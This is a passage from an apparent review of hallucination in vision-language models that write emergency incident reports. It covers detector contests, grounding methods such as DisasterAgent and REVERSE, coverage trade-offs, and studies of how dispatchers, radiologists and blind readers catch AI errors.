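TÜRKSAT came first in English and vroom-vroom in the other three languages on correlation. But the order at the top is uncertain, because TÜRKSAT's rank varied from first to tenth when Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly redrew the English test set at random. Training for the task seems to matter more than the underlying model's reputation. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B from the team medusa scored 0.53 on correlation in English, while a system built on Claude Haiku 4.5 without such training scored 0.40. Part of this advantage may come from learning where these annotators tended to start and end their marks. The contest provided about 15,000 annotated answers for training, but an emergency service would have no comparable set.

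A system that marks nothing scores 0.19 because it gets full credit for error-free answers. USP and the other text-only team, L1cache, both averaged just under 0.40 on correlation, so they achieved about half of the best systems' improvement over that baseline without using the images. This is possible because some claims, such as a statement about a stranger's job, are doubtful whatever the picture shows. A text-only detector might flag the failed levee for the same reason, but it would treat "an ambulance is on scene" the same way whether or not the photo showed one.

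### Why people wrote some of the errors

The contest used SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues' dataset, in which 1,600 of the 20,000 answers contain errors that people made on purpose. Answers from real models go out of date as new models appear, and a detector trained on them may learn patterns specific to one model instead of learning to spot errors. A random sample of real answers also contains few misreadings and miscounts, and using a model to pick more of them makes the test depend on that model's judgement. Human writers could aim for equal numbers of four error types. They imitated a chatbot's style, put one type of error in each answer, and made sure a reader could find it by checking the image. They wrote 400 of the 1,600 answers, and the rest are machine translations that people checked and corrected.

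Artificial errors are useful only if detectors rank in roughly the same order on them as on real errors. Mickus and colleagues compared the scores of ten VLM judges on human-written and model-written errors and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.92, depending on which model wrote the answers. In the contest, team rankings on human-written answers and on randomly chosen model answers correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 when teams were ranked by the correlation measure that ignores error types.

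The scores don't transfer as well. In English, vroom-vroom scored 0.68 on human-written answers but 0.44 on random model answers, where the text-only L1cache also scored 0.44. About 30% of those random answers contained no marked error, so a system could do well there just by recognising which answers to leave unmarked. On the human-written answers, nearly all of which contained an error, L1cache scored only 0.30. To learn how a detector would perform on its own reports, a service should therefore test it on a random sample of them, and use written-in errors to check whether the detector uses the picture.

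### Which errors were hardest to find

The teams' F1 scores differed greatly by type of error. These are the English results.

| Type of error | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Misreading of text | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Mischaracterisation | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Invention | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.24 |

Miscounting was the easiest type of error to detect, even though VLMs themselves count badly. This is probably because a counting error usually sits in a single number word, so it is clear what to mark. An invention can run over a whole sentence and is easy to confuse with a mischaracterisation, which makes errors like the invented ambulance among the hardest to detect. If a system marked the right sentence with the wrong label, its score would fall more than its usefulness to a dispatcher.

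Human annotators didn't fully agree on the errors either. Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on whether an answer contained any hallucination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.41 for random model answers and 0.57 for human-written ones, so two annotators gave the same verdict about 70% and 78% of the time. In model-written English answers, the passages marked by two annotators overlapped by 0.35 on average. TÜRKSAT's overlap with the annotators was 0.44 to 0.46 on similar answers. These overlap scores aren't directly comparable, because the contest combined the marks of all three annotators, but they suggest that detectors fall short of a perfect score partly because of unclear boundaries and judgement calls, which better detectors couldn't remove.

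The submitted systems also missed many errors. Across the four languages, annotators marked no errors in 18.5% of the test answers, while the systems marked none in an average of 34.9%. Even if the systems left every error-free answer unmarked, nearly half of their unmarked answers contained something that at least one annotator had marked. Systems that marked little or nothing probably inflate the 34.9% average. At this level of performance, someone would still need to compare an unflagged report with the photo.

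## Tying each statement to visible evidence

A dispatcher could check a report faster if each statement came with the part of the image that supports it. This is an example of grounding, which means tying a statement to its evidence, such as a region of the image or the output of a measuring tool. Some systems gather the evidence before writing. Others use a model trained to draw boxes on the image, rewrite low-confidence phrases or prefer corrected answers. These methods are meant to make the text more accurate as it is written, whereas a detector only flags errors in finished text.

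### How DisasterAgent builds a report

DisasterAgent (Li et al., November 2026) writes reports from two satellite images of the same place, one taken before a disaster and one after. It uses the VLM Qwen3.5-27B without further training and works in four steps.

1. The VLM reads the request and plans which tools to run, and ordinary code runs them. One tool names the type of disaster, two grade the damage to buildings, and one finds flooded or blocked roads. A general tool, SAM 3, outlines anything the plan names, such as water or farmland.
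2. The software stores every outlined region in a graph. It links each region to its three nearest neighbours and to the region it overlaps most in the other image.
3. The VLM reads a summary of the graph and writes short claims, each with a list of the regions behind it. In a separate call, the same VLM sees only the two images and one claim, and rates its confidence in the claim from 0 to 1. The software drops claims that score below 0.7. It also draws the regions on the images, coloured by damage, and retrieves descriptions of three similar past disasters.
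4. The VLM writes the report from the images and all of this evidence, with numbered citations. Each number leads to a claim, its confidence score and its regions. A second pass adds advice on recovery.

The links between the two dates depend on a simple rule. If *A* is a region's outline before the disaster and *B* is its best match afterwards, then

overlap = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|  growth = |*B*| / |*A*|

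| Overlap | Same label? | Growth | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | – | – | Disappeared |
| 0.3 or more | No | – | Transitioned to the new label |
| 0.3 or more | Yes | Above 1.5 | Expanded |
| 0.3 or more | Yes | Below 0.667 | Shrunk |
| 0.3 or more | Yes | In between | Maintained |

A region in the later image counts as having appeared if no earlier region overlaps it by at least 0.3.

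In one flood, a body of water grew from 79,039 pixels to 173,648. The ratio of the two areas was 2.197, so the software recorded the water as expanded, and the report cited a claim that it had grown to about 2.2 times its former area. If the later area included all of the earlier one, their overlap was 79,039 / 173,648, or 0.46. For the overlap to reach 0.3, the later area had to include at least 74% of the earlier one.

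The rule fails for the largest floods. Overlap can't exceed the old area divided by the new area, so it always falls below 0.3 when water grows to more than 3.3 times its original area. The software would record a river that grew fourfold as one body of water disappearing and another appearing. Small objects have a similar problem when the two images don't line up exactly. If an undamaged building 10 pixels wide appears 6 pixels to the side in the second image, its overlap is 4/16, or 0.25, and the software records it as having disappeared. The VLM also sees the images and the damage grades, so it may still describe the scene correctly, but the graph would contain false evidence for it to cite.

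### Where the gains came from

On DisasterM3, the satellite test from Wang and colleagues, DisasterAgent's reports scored an average of 3.05 out of 5, compared with 2.37 for the same VLM alone. The published improvement of 13.5% is a share of the five-point scale, and the improvement relative to the starting score is about 28%. On RSCC, a set of 988 image pairs with reference descriptions, similarity to the reference rose from 51.84% to 67.18%. This measure compares the overall meaning of two texts, so like BERTScore it can miss a single wrong fact.

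Li and colleagues also added the parts one at a time and scored the reports on DisasterM3.

| Version | Damage description | Recovery advice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM alone | 1.88 | 2.86 | 2.37 |
| With tools | 2.36 | 3.15 | 2.76 |
| With tools and graph | 2.59 | 2.96 | 2.78 |
| Full system | 2.87 | 3.22 | 3.05 |

The tools alone provided more than half of the gain. On RSCC, they provided about nine tenths of the gain, since EarthAgent, an earlier system given the same tools, scored 65.88%.

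Removing the checked claims from the full system lowered the factual correctness of its descriptions from 2.88 to 2.56, and removing the past disasters lowered it to 2.60. Removing the regions drawn on the images barely changed it (2.89), so the drawings didn't make the report more correct, though they may help a reader check it.

The past disasters come from DisasterM3's own training data, so they may help partly by showing the model how the reference reports are written. Some of the damage tools were also trained on that data, so a new type of disaster would be a harder test.

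Even with this evidence, the reports scored only 2.88 out of 5 for factual correctness, and many statements had no citation. Reports averaged 3.4 citations on DisasterM3, where about 5% had none, and 1.9 on RSCC, where about 15% had none. One wildfire report cites evidence for the fire, the burned vegetation and the intact roads, but not for its statements that there are no buildings, water or farmland.

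In another example, the VLM alone mistook an explosion for a tsunami and described erosion along the shore. DisasterAgent identified the explosion and received full marks for factual correctness, but it described a destroyed warehouse on the right side of the image, while the reference describes damaged buildings in the centre and at the bottom. Either the judge missed a difference that could send crews to the wrong place, or the reference is incomplete.

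### What a model's check of its own claims is worth

The same VLM writes DisasterAgent's claims and scores them. The scoring call is partly independent because its input includes neither the graph nor the model's earlier text, so it could catch a tool's error, such as a shadow labeled as water. But the model's learned assumptions about disasters affect both calls.

Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are false and that the check passes 90% of the true ones. If the false claims are tool errors that the VLM can easily detect, the check might pass only 20% of them. The report would draw on 76 claims, of which 4 (5%) are false. If the false claims fit the VLM's learned expectations of a scene, the check might pass 80% of them, leaving 16 false claims among 88 (18%), barely below the original 20%.

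The check can also remove true claims, because the VLM is sometimes less accurate than the tools it is checking. Alone, it named the right type of disaster 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the full system. It may reject a correct claim about an explosion if it misclassifies the explosion as a tsunami. Li and colleagues argue that VLMs are more reliable at judging a claim than at writing one, which would reduce this problem. But their test removed both the claims and the check, so it doesn't isolate the check's effect. A direct test would insert false claims, count how many score above 0.7, and repeat this with a different VLM as the checker.

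A citation can also point to a wrong tool result. The claim that the water grew 2.2 times matches the graph because the model took the figure from it. If the tool had outlined wet mud as water, the claim would still match the graph, but both would be wrong. A reader would have to look at the outline on the image to notice the error.

### Linking phrases to boxes

For a single photo, a system can link each phrase to a box around the thing it describes. In *GroundCap* (2025), a model describes the whole image, then describes each detected object from a close crop, and finally combines these descriptions into one caption whose phrases point to the detected objects. *FLAVARS* (2025) puts pixel coordinates into captions of aerial images. GPT-4V wrote both the captions and the coordinates, so one misreading of the image could affect both.

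On the flooded street, a box for the invented second person would have to enclose either an empty piece of roof or the same person again, so a dispatcher could see the mistake at a glance. Claims about absence or cause are harder to mark with a box. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) handles this by sorting claims into supported, contradicted and neutral, where neutral means that the image leaves the question open, as it would for "A levee has failed." Neutral claims get no box. For a contradicted claim, the box shows what is there instead. The boxes illustrate the verdict but can't correct it, because the software adds them afterward.

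A box can be in the right place even when the phrase attached to it is wrong. In tests by Diba and colleagues, GPT-5's box scores fell when the phrase also had to match. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) gives examples in which a model drew a box around a rhino but called it an elephant, and drew one around an apple but wrongly called it peeled. The model also described a nonexistent woman in a painting and drew a box for her.

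A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a correct box. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 994 questions, asking for both an answer and a box. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 74.8% of the answers right but only 39.6% of the boxes, so at least 35% of its responses combined a right answer with a wrong box. The 7-billion-parameter version answered almost as well (73.1%) and got 64.3% of the boxes right. Asking for the box first raised the larger model's box accuracy to 75.4%, but its answer accuracy fell to 9.6%, probably because it stopped answering in the expected form, not because it could no longer interpret the images.

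Models also have trouble pointing to errors. *GAVEL* (2026) tested whether models could find the mistake in a caption and box the relevant region. Some found the incorrect phrase but boxed the region imprecisely, while others drew a plausible box but gave a partly wrong explanation. *From Scenes to Elements* (2026) asked models to cite the visible elements behind their descriptions. Even in the best setup, more than half of the sentences had no supporting element. The test compares citations with the elements the system predicted to be visible, so a citation could count as correct even if the prediction was wrong.

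### Does learning to draw boxes reduce hallucination?

Earlier papers reported that models trained to locate objects invent fewer of them, but Geigle and colleagues objected that the evidence came mostly from yes-or-no questions about objects, often on COCO photos that the models had seen in training. They trained otherwise identical models with and without two tasks involving bounding boxes: matching descriptions to image regions and writing captions that include coordinates. The table shows the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated in ordinary captions of Objects365 photos, as measured by a version of CHAIR that matches words by meaning.

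| Language model | No box tasks | Both box tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Vicuna 7B with a different connector | 15.8% | 16.7% |

Two models improved and two got slightly worse. Adding the caption task to the first task made all four clearly better at placing boxes, so they learned the skill, but their captions did not become consistently more truthful. Making the models write coordinates in their captions reduced hallucinations on these photos by up to 2.4 percentage points, but the share of labelled objects that the captions covered fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

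Geigle and colleagues acknowledge that they used less training data than many other projects and can't rule out a benefit at a larger scale. The captions in the table were also only about ten words long, which left less room for invented details than an incident report would.

*PostAlign* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found larger benefits from a different design. It added a separate module to LLaVA-1.5 that draws boxes and outlines, and trained the model to produce a special token when the object in question isn't there. On HaloQuest, a set of questions designed to provoke hallucinations, human raters judged the following shares of answers correct.

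| Version | Question assumes something false | Image doesn't settle the answer | Visually difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 2.0% | 2.5% | 23.5% |
| Boxes and outlines | 9.9% | 9.9% | 33.9% |
| Boxes, outlines and a "not there" token | 33.2% | 31.4% | 38.3% |

The "not there" token helped most when the right response was to reject the question. This fits the finding by Ahmed and colleagues that training data contain too few examples of declining, so models rarely do it. Since no version had the token without the boxes, the results don't show whether the boxes were needed for that gain.

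The two studies conflict less than they seem to. When *PostAlign* tested coordinates written as ordinary text, as Geigle and colleagues had done, accuracy on POPE's hardest questions rose only from 78.2% to at most 80.6%, compared with 82.3% for the full design. But these tests all used questions, so they don't address the objection about free-written text. For incident reports, the case for box training remains weak, while teaching a model to recognise when something is absent looks more promising.

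### Rewriting doubtful passages

A model can also check its phrases as it writes them. In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) built REVERSE, which does this with one VLM. They took an existing training set and added about 2.9 million wrong answers, with markers around the key phrases. Each key phrase ends with one of two markers, depending on whether the image supports it. During training, the words inside an unsupported phrase don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to recognise such phrases without learning to write them.

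While generating text, REVERSE tracks the probability of the "unsupported" marker. If that probability exceeds a threshold, normally 0.003 for LLaVA, REVERSE deletes text back to the last supported phrase and tries again at a higher temperature. It can also add a hint listing the doubtful phrases to the prompt. After ten failed attempts it goes back to the previous sentence boundary, and after fifty it returns the text with a warning.

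Suppose the model has written "One person is on the porch roof, and a second person". If the marker's probability rises to 0.01, the software would delete "a second person" and let the model continue differently. This works only if the model has low confidence in the phrase. If it has high confidence in an ambulance that is not in the image, the error could pass, as it could in DisasterAgent's check.

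With LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photos, REVERSE reduced the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated from 15.4% to 10.3%. On AMBER, training alone lowered the rate from 7.8% to 7.2%, and rewriting lowered it to 6.0%.

*Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* uses a fine-tuned detector to list the wrong words in a drone image's caption and a second model to correct them. Among the correctors that were also given the image, the best one reduced the share of captions with a false object from 47.9% to 19.7%. People checked 100 captions corrected by a smaller model and judged 80 to be less hallucinated than the originals and one to be more hallucinated.

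The corrector needs the image to replace a wrong word with the right one. Without it, one model changed a wrongly named truck to a vague "vehicle", and another left the phrase "a parked next to a tree", with no noun. But seeing the image can also lead the corrector to make new mistakes. When GPT-5.2 received a perfect list of the wrong words, 5.8% of its corrected captions had a false object if it worked from text alone, compared with 11.7% if it also saw the image.

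The detector is the main weakness. It found every error in only 40% of the captions with multiple errors, and fire trucks were among the objects it often got wrong. A crash report with an invented fire truck and a wrong number of cars could easily still contain one of these errors after correction.

### Training on corrected answers

Another approach changes the model itself by showing it pairs of answers to the same question, one with hallucinations and one corrected. Preference training raises the probability of the corrected answer relative to the faulty one. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026), in *Beyond Seeing*, tested a version that takes the severity of the error into account. Write *p* for the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, *p*₀ for the probability before training, *y*⁺ for the corrected answer and *y*⁻ for the faulty one. The training gap and the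 loss are

Δ = log [*p*(*y*⁺) / *p*(*y*⁻)] − log [*p*₀(*y*⁺) / *p*₀(*y*⁻)]

loss = −log σ(β × (Δ − λ*s*))

Severity *s* is 1/3 for a minor error, 2/3 for a moderate one and 1 for a major one. If an answer has several errors, *s* is the average of their severities. A more severe error requires a larger gap for the same loss. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary preference training.

The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 8,000 pairs that an AI judge had approved. On the Object HalBench test, severity-weighted training reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 53.0% to 36.0%, while ordinary preference training reduced it to 37.7%. On AMBER, ordinary training did slightly better, with 25.2% compared with 25.5%. Neither method improved the model's F1 score on POPE.

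The settings may explain why the weighting made so little difference. With β at 0.1 and λ at 0.5, a major error pushes the model at most about 3% harder than a minor one with the same gap. A larger λ would test the idea better. The comparison also changed both the training pairs and the loss, and Alqahtani and colleagues report no repeated runs.

The severity scale rates how seriously an error affects the answer, not how much harm it could cause, so using it for dispatch would require new ratings from emergency staff.

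### The cost of caution

Hallucinations can also fall because a model mentions less. REVERSE shows this trade-off clearly because its threshold is adjustable. The table compares its two settings with preference training, using AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Coverage is the share of labelled objects that the description mentions. The last column is a rough calculation from the other two.

| Method | Coverage | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | True objects lost per hallucination removed |
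|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSE, normal threshold | 51.0% → 52.2% | 7.8% → 6.0% | None |
| REVERSE, strict threshold | 51.0% → 26.9% | 7.8% → 4.0% | About 7.5 |
| Ordinary preference training | 51.7% → 49.9% | 7.7% → 5.2% | About 1.1 |
| Severity-weighted training | 51.7% → 49.6% | 7.7% → 5.3% | About 1.4 |

For example, if the photos contained 100 labelled objects, LLaVA would originally mention 51 of them and invent about 4. With the strict threshold, it would mention 27 and invent about 1. This is an improvement only if an invented object is more than 7.5 times as harmful as the average omission. Most omissions are harmless, but a model is likely to assign low confidence to a half-hidden casualty or a thin power line, which the threshold could then remove from the report.

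Other methods also show a tension between avoiding false details and describing everything visible. *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) steers each word towards visual evidence, which reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on AMBER from 44.5% to 5.6%. Coverage also fell, especially for a second model, InstructBLIP. The paper considers this acceptable because false objects matter more than coverage in that test, but it might not be acceptable to a fire crew. Conversely, *CCCaption* (2026) reports that a captioning model rewarded only for completeness hallucinated more than the model it started from, and it proposes rewarding correctness as well.

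A model can hallucinate less without losing coverage, as REVERSE did at its normal threshold. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) describes a method that adds missing details to captions and removes false ones. When GPT-4o answered POPE's questions from the captions alone, both precision and recall improved.

Letting a model answer "unknown" can also make it less accurate on questions that do have an answer. On HaloQuest, REVERSE's strict threshold raised LLaVA's accuracy from 10.7% to 58.8% on questions that couldn't be answered from the image, but lowered it from 39.5% to 18.7% on visually difficult questions that could. If all fields of a report counted equally and behaved like these two kinds of question, the strict threshold would get more fields right overall only if more than about 30% of them couldn't be filled in from the photo.

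An M/ETHANE report could easily pass that mark, since several of its fields require information that a photo often can't show. But a single threshold would make the model equally cautious about hazards, where a doubtful sighting is still worth reporting. Thresholds could instead vary by field, so that the model leaves the location as "unknown" but still writes "possible power line in the water, not confirmed". The wording of the fields also matters. A dispatcher can check "one casualty visible" against the photo, while "one casualty" also implies that nobody is inside the house.

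## How people use these reports: reader studies, surveys and incidents

Even the best of these methods leaves some errors in the text, so an emergency service would rely on a person to catch them. How well the person does this depends on whether they can see the picture and whether finding errors is their main task. The experiments so far tested students, volunteers, blind users and radiologists, and the one large trial with dispatchers involved phone calls rather than pictures.

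### Comparing a description with a picture

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a photo for six seconds and then a sentence about it, one word at a time. The 120 sentences came from descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and half contained a hallucination. Participants were right 84% of the time about whether a sentence matched the photo. They recognised 91% of false relations, 89% of false objects and 86% of false attributes, such as a wrong count.

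All three rates are above the overall score, so participants must have done worse on the true sentences. The figures imply that they caught about 88% of the false sentences but also rejected about 20% of the true ones. If only 5% of the sentences had been false and these rates had stayed the same, about four in five of the sentences they rejected would have been true. A dispatcher could look at the photo again, which should prevent many of these wrong rejections.

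The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity. Within about a tenth of a second, false words that participants recognised as false produced a stronger response than true words, but false words that they missed did not. This suggests that people often miss an error because nothing about it strikes them as odd. If so, telling dispatchers to check anything that looks doubtful would do little to catch the most convincing errors.

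Some errors are much harder to spot than others. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, gave volunteers 15 seconds to find the one wrong word in a short description, with the image in view. Five people judged each description. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. By these definitions, 351 errors were obvious and 219 were elusive.

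For one photo of a boat, all participants noticed that the sky was not "cloudless", but only 20% noticed that the boat was not made of wood. The median response to the wood claim took only 2.3 seconds. The errors that were easy to notice tended to be invented objects or a wrong overall scene, and the ones that were hard to notice tended to involve materials, small details or relations between things. A dispatcher who looks at the photo should therefore catch an invented ambulance more easily than a wrong water level.

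These counts don't show how common elusive errors are in ordinary reports. The researchers left out errors of intermediate difficulty, and they told the model to speculate boldly and never to answer "unclear" or "unknown". But an incident form that requires an answer in every field could have a similar effect on a model.

Pang and colleagues also tried to reduce each kind of error separately. They averaged a model's internal activity on descriptions with one kind of error and subtracted the average for correct descriptions. This gives a direction **r**, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed part of that direction from each internal vector **x**:

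**x**′ = **x** − α(**r** · **x**)**r**

where α sets the strength. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing the direction for obvious errors reduced wrong judgements by 32% on obvious errors and 25% on elusive ones. Across the models tested, each direction worked best on its own kind of error. If people reliably catch obvious errors, developers should give priority to the elusive ones. However, this test asked models whether a description was right, so it doesn't show that they would write fewer elusive errors.

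### Checking a description without the picture

A dispatcher who reads the report but never opens the photo is in a similar position to a blind person using an image description app. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, gave 15 blind people up to four minutes per image to report any unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. For three images they received a single description, and for another three a list of nine descriptions written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the last three, software merged the nine descriptions into one text and summarised where they agreed and disagreed.

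| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims found, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, from 1 to 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

False alarms rose with the number of claims reported, but precision did not fall. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 78% of the reported claims were unreliable with one description and 88% with the merged text. Participants also found many more errors with the merged text, but this is harder to interpret because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The study didn't count the errors that participants missed, so the share they caught is unknown.

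Disagreement between descriptions prompted 112 of the 118 reports made with the merged text. As a result, one participant doubted a correct statement about Romania that only some of the models had mentioned. RadFlag can make the same kind of mistake. Disagreement would not have warned participants about an error that all nine descriptions shared.

People who saw only one description had to rely on weaker clues, such as missing details or words like "perhaps". One participant trusted a chart description that contained a factual error because it had no hedging words. Hedging can therefore help readers only if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. A model that writes "an ambulance is on scene" could seem more reliable than one that writes "possible ambulance", even when the hedge is warranted.

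This is the closest available evidence on highlighting doubtful passages. No published trial seems to have tested how dispatchers check emergency reports with and without highlights. Highlights could direct readers to the claims that need checking, but they could also make readers too confident in the unmarked text.

### Looking for errors and taking advice

Experts can find many errors when asked to look for them. For *RadMatch* (2026), a method for evaluating medical reports, researchers planted errors in reports and asked radiologists to mark any they found. In reports with five to seven planted errors, the radiologists marked an average of 4.2. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

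The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71% of the hallucinations as insignificant. This supports having dispatchers and crews, rather than developers, decide how heavily to weight errors in emergency reports.

People can judge images much less accurately when a machine gives them wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. In 12 of the 40 cases, the researchers deliberately presented a wrong rating as the AI's suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

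These radiologists had the images in front of them, so seeing the picture doesn't guarantee an independent judgement. But the suggestion was a single rating on a difficult image, and most people would find it easier to see that a street has no ambulance. The closest parallel in an emergency report is a judgement such as how severe the damage is or how urgent a crash is, where even a careful reader may be unsure.

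A label saying that AI wrote the report may not prevent this. In another experiment described in the same paper, Gaube and colleagues gave readers advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. An older study found that wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it. A report that omits a power line could similarly make a dispatcher less likely to notice the line in the photo.

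*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot study, gave radiologists simulated AI drafts, some with deliberate errors, and found no significant change in the number of errors in their final reports. But the study was too small to rule out a meaningful increase, and its simulated drafts may have contained different errors from those a real model makes.

Dispatchers might catch more errors if they noted what they see in the photo before reading the report, because they could then compare the report with their own notes. This would take extra time, so a trial would have to measure both the errors caught and the delay.

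### Machine alerts in a dispatch centre

The strongest evidence from real emergency calls suggests the opposite problem, that people don't act on a machine's correct advice. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical services from September 2018 to December 2019. Software analysed calls and estimated every second whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. When it flagged a suspected arrest, the dispatcher saw an alert on screen in a random half of the calls. In the other half, the software recorded the alert but didn't show it.

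The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to recognition | About 1.7 minutes | About 1.7 minutes |

None of the differences was statistically significant (*P* = .15 for recognition), but the published numbers are compatible with anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7, so a useful benefit can't be ruled out. Blomberg and colleagues planned for a difference of 10 points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points.

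There was so little room for improvement partly because the trial included only arrests that the software had detected, which were probably easier to recognise. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The software could not help with the arrests it missed, and it processed only about three quarters of all calls because of technical downtime.

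The dispatchers had good reason not to follow every alert, since only 17.8% were right. This is close to the 12% to 18% estimated earlier for resampling flags when 5% of claims are false. Following all the alerts in both groups would have identified 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That could still be worthwhile, because a patient can die if a cardiac arrest is missed, but the extra responses would use crews that other patients might need.

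The mammogram experiment and this trial don't necessarily conflict. In the mammogram study, 70% of the suggestions were right, so trusting them was more reasonable. The dispatchers could also keep questioning the caller, whereas a radiologist had only the image. The trial is better evidence about how dispatchers might treat a detector's warnings than about how they would treat a written report, because they can ignore an alert and carry on with the call, but a report may be their only source of information about a photo they haven't opened.

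### Chest X-ray reports in an emergency department

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five medical VLMs on chest X-rays of 478 patients who had come to a Korean emergency department with fever or breathing problems. Three radiologists rated the models' reports and the hospital radiologists' original reports without being told who had written them. In the table, a serious disagreement is an unacceptable and clinically significant miss, and an acceptable report is one that needed at most minor revision.

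| Writer | Median length in words | Reports with a hallucination | Serious disagreement | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital radiologists | 5 | 0.1% | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| AIRead | 10 | 0.3% | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 5.4% | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 11.0% | 43.0% | 41.1% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 12.3% | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 65.6% |

The study's hallucination rates are not comparable with most others because it defined hallucination much more narrowly. It counted only information that no single frontal X-ray could provide, such as a patient's history or a comparison with an earlier image. Hallucinations in this sense are close to unsupported inferences, like the claim that a levee has failed. When Lingshu reported a breathing tube that wasn't there, the study counted the error as a false positive, not a hallucination.

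These false positives were far more common. CT scans from the same day showed no cloudy areas in the lungs of 221 patients, but AIRead reported them in 65 of these patients (29%) and hospital radiologists in 33 (15%). AIRead also found more of the real cloudy areas, 78% compared with the radiologists' 61%. A service that looked only at AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% could badly underestimate how often AIRead reports something that isn't there.

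Clear writing was also a poor guide to accuracy. The raters judged the language clear in 88.0% of Lingshu's reports and 78.1% of the hospital radiologists' reports, but Lingshu had the most serious disagreements.

Two authors hold shares in Soombit.ai, the company behind AIRead, though a colleague without ties to the company controlled the data and the analysis. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since a five-word report is easy to tell from one of 275 words. The hospital radiologists may have done worse than usual because a strike by junior doctors increased their workload during part of the study.

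Models for the same task can differ greatly, and this is the finding most likely to apply to photographs too. A service would therefore have to test the exact model it plans to use. The rates themselves probably won't apply, because phone photos lack the standard view of X-rays. Lim and colleagues also didn't test whether radiologists who edit an AI draft notice its errors, which a service would need to know before relying on human review.

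### What emergency centres use now

The December 2026 survey that Carey reported found that 42% of US 911 centres use or are trying out AI, but it does not show how well people check the output. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to cover the same survey, and its higher figure probably includes centres that are only considering AI. APCO International, a professional association, organised the survey with RapidSOS, which sells technology to 911 centres and so has an interest in showing demand.

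The routine tasks that respondents wanted AI to start with mostly involve audio, such as handling non-emergency calls. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some centres already use AI for these calls because they are short of staff. AI can also work on text, for example by summarising a transcribed call. Interpreting pictures was not among the respondents' priorities.

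In June, Motorola Solutions (2026) announced AI agents for real-time translation and "pre-dispatch intelligence", a term that could cover many kinds of input. *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) describes products from Motorola, Axon and Carbyne that aim to reduce call handlers' workload. It is unclear whether any of these products writes descriptions of callers' photos or videos. Many centres can receive such images, but a link that opens a caller's camera shows the dispatcher the picture without generating a description of it.

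Emergency services may also use AI for some time before the public learns of it. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate emergency calls or set dispatch priorities as high-risk. Changes agreed in 2026 delayed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

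### What happened in three incidents

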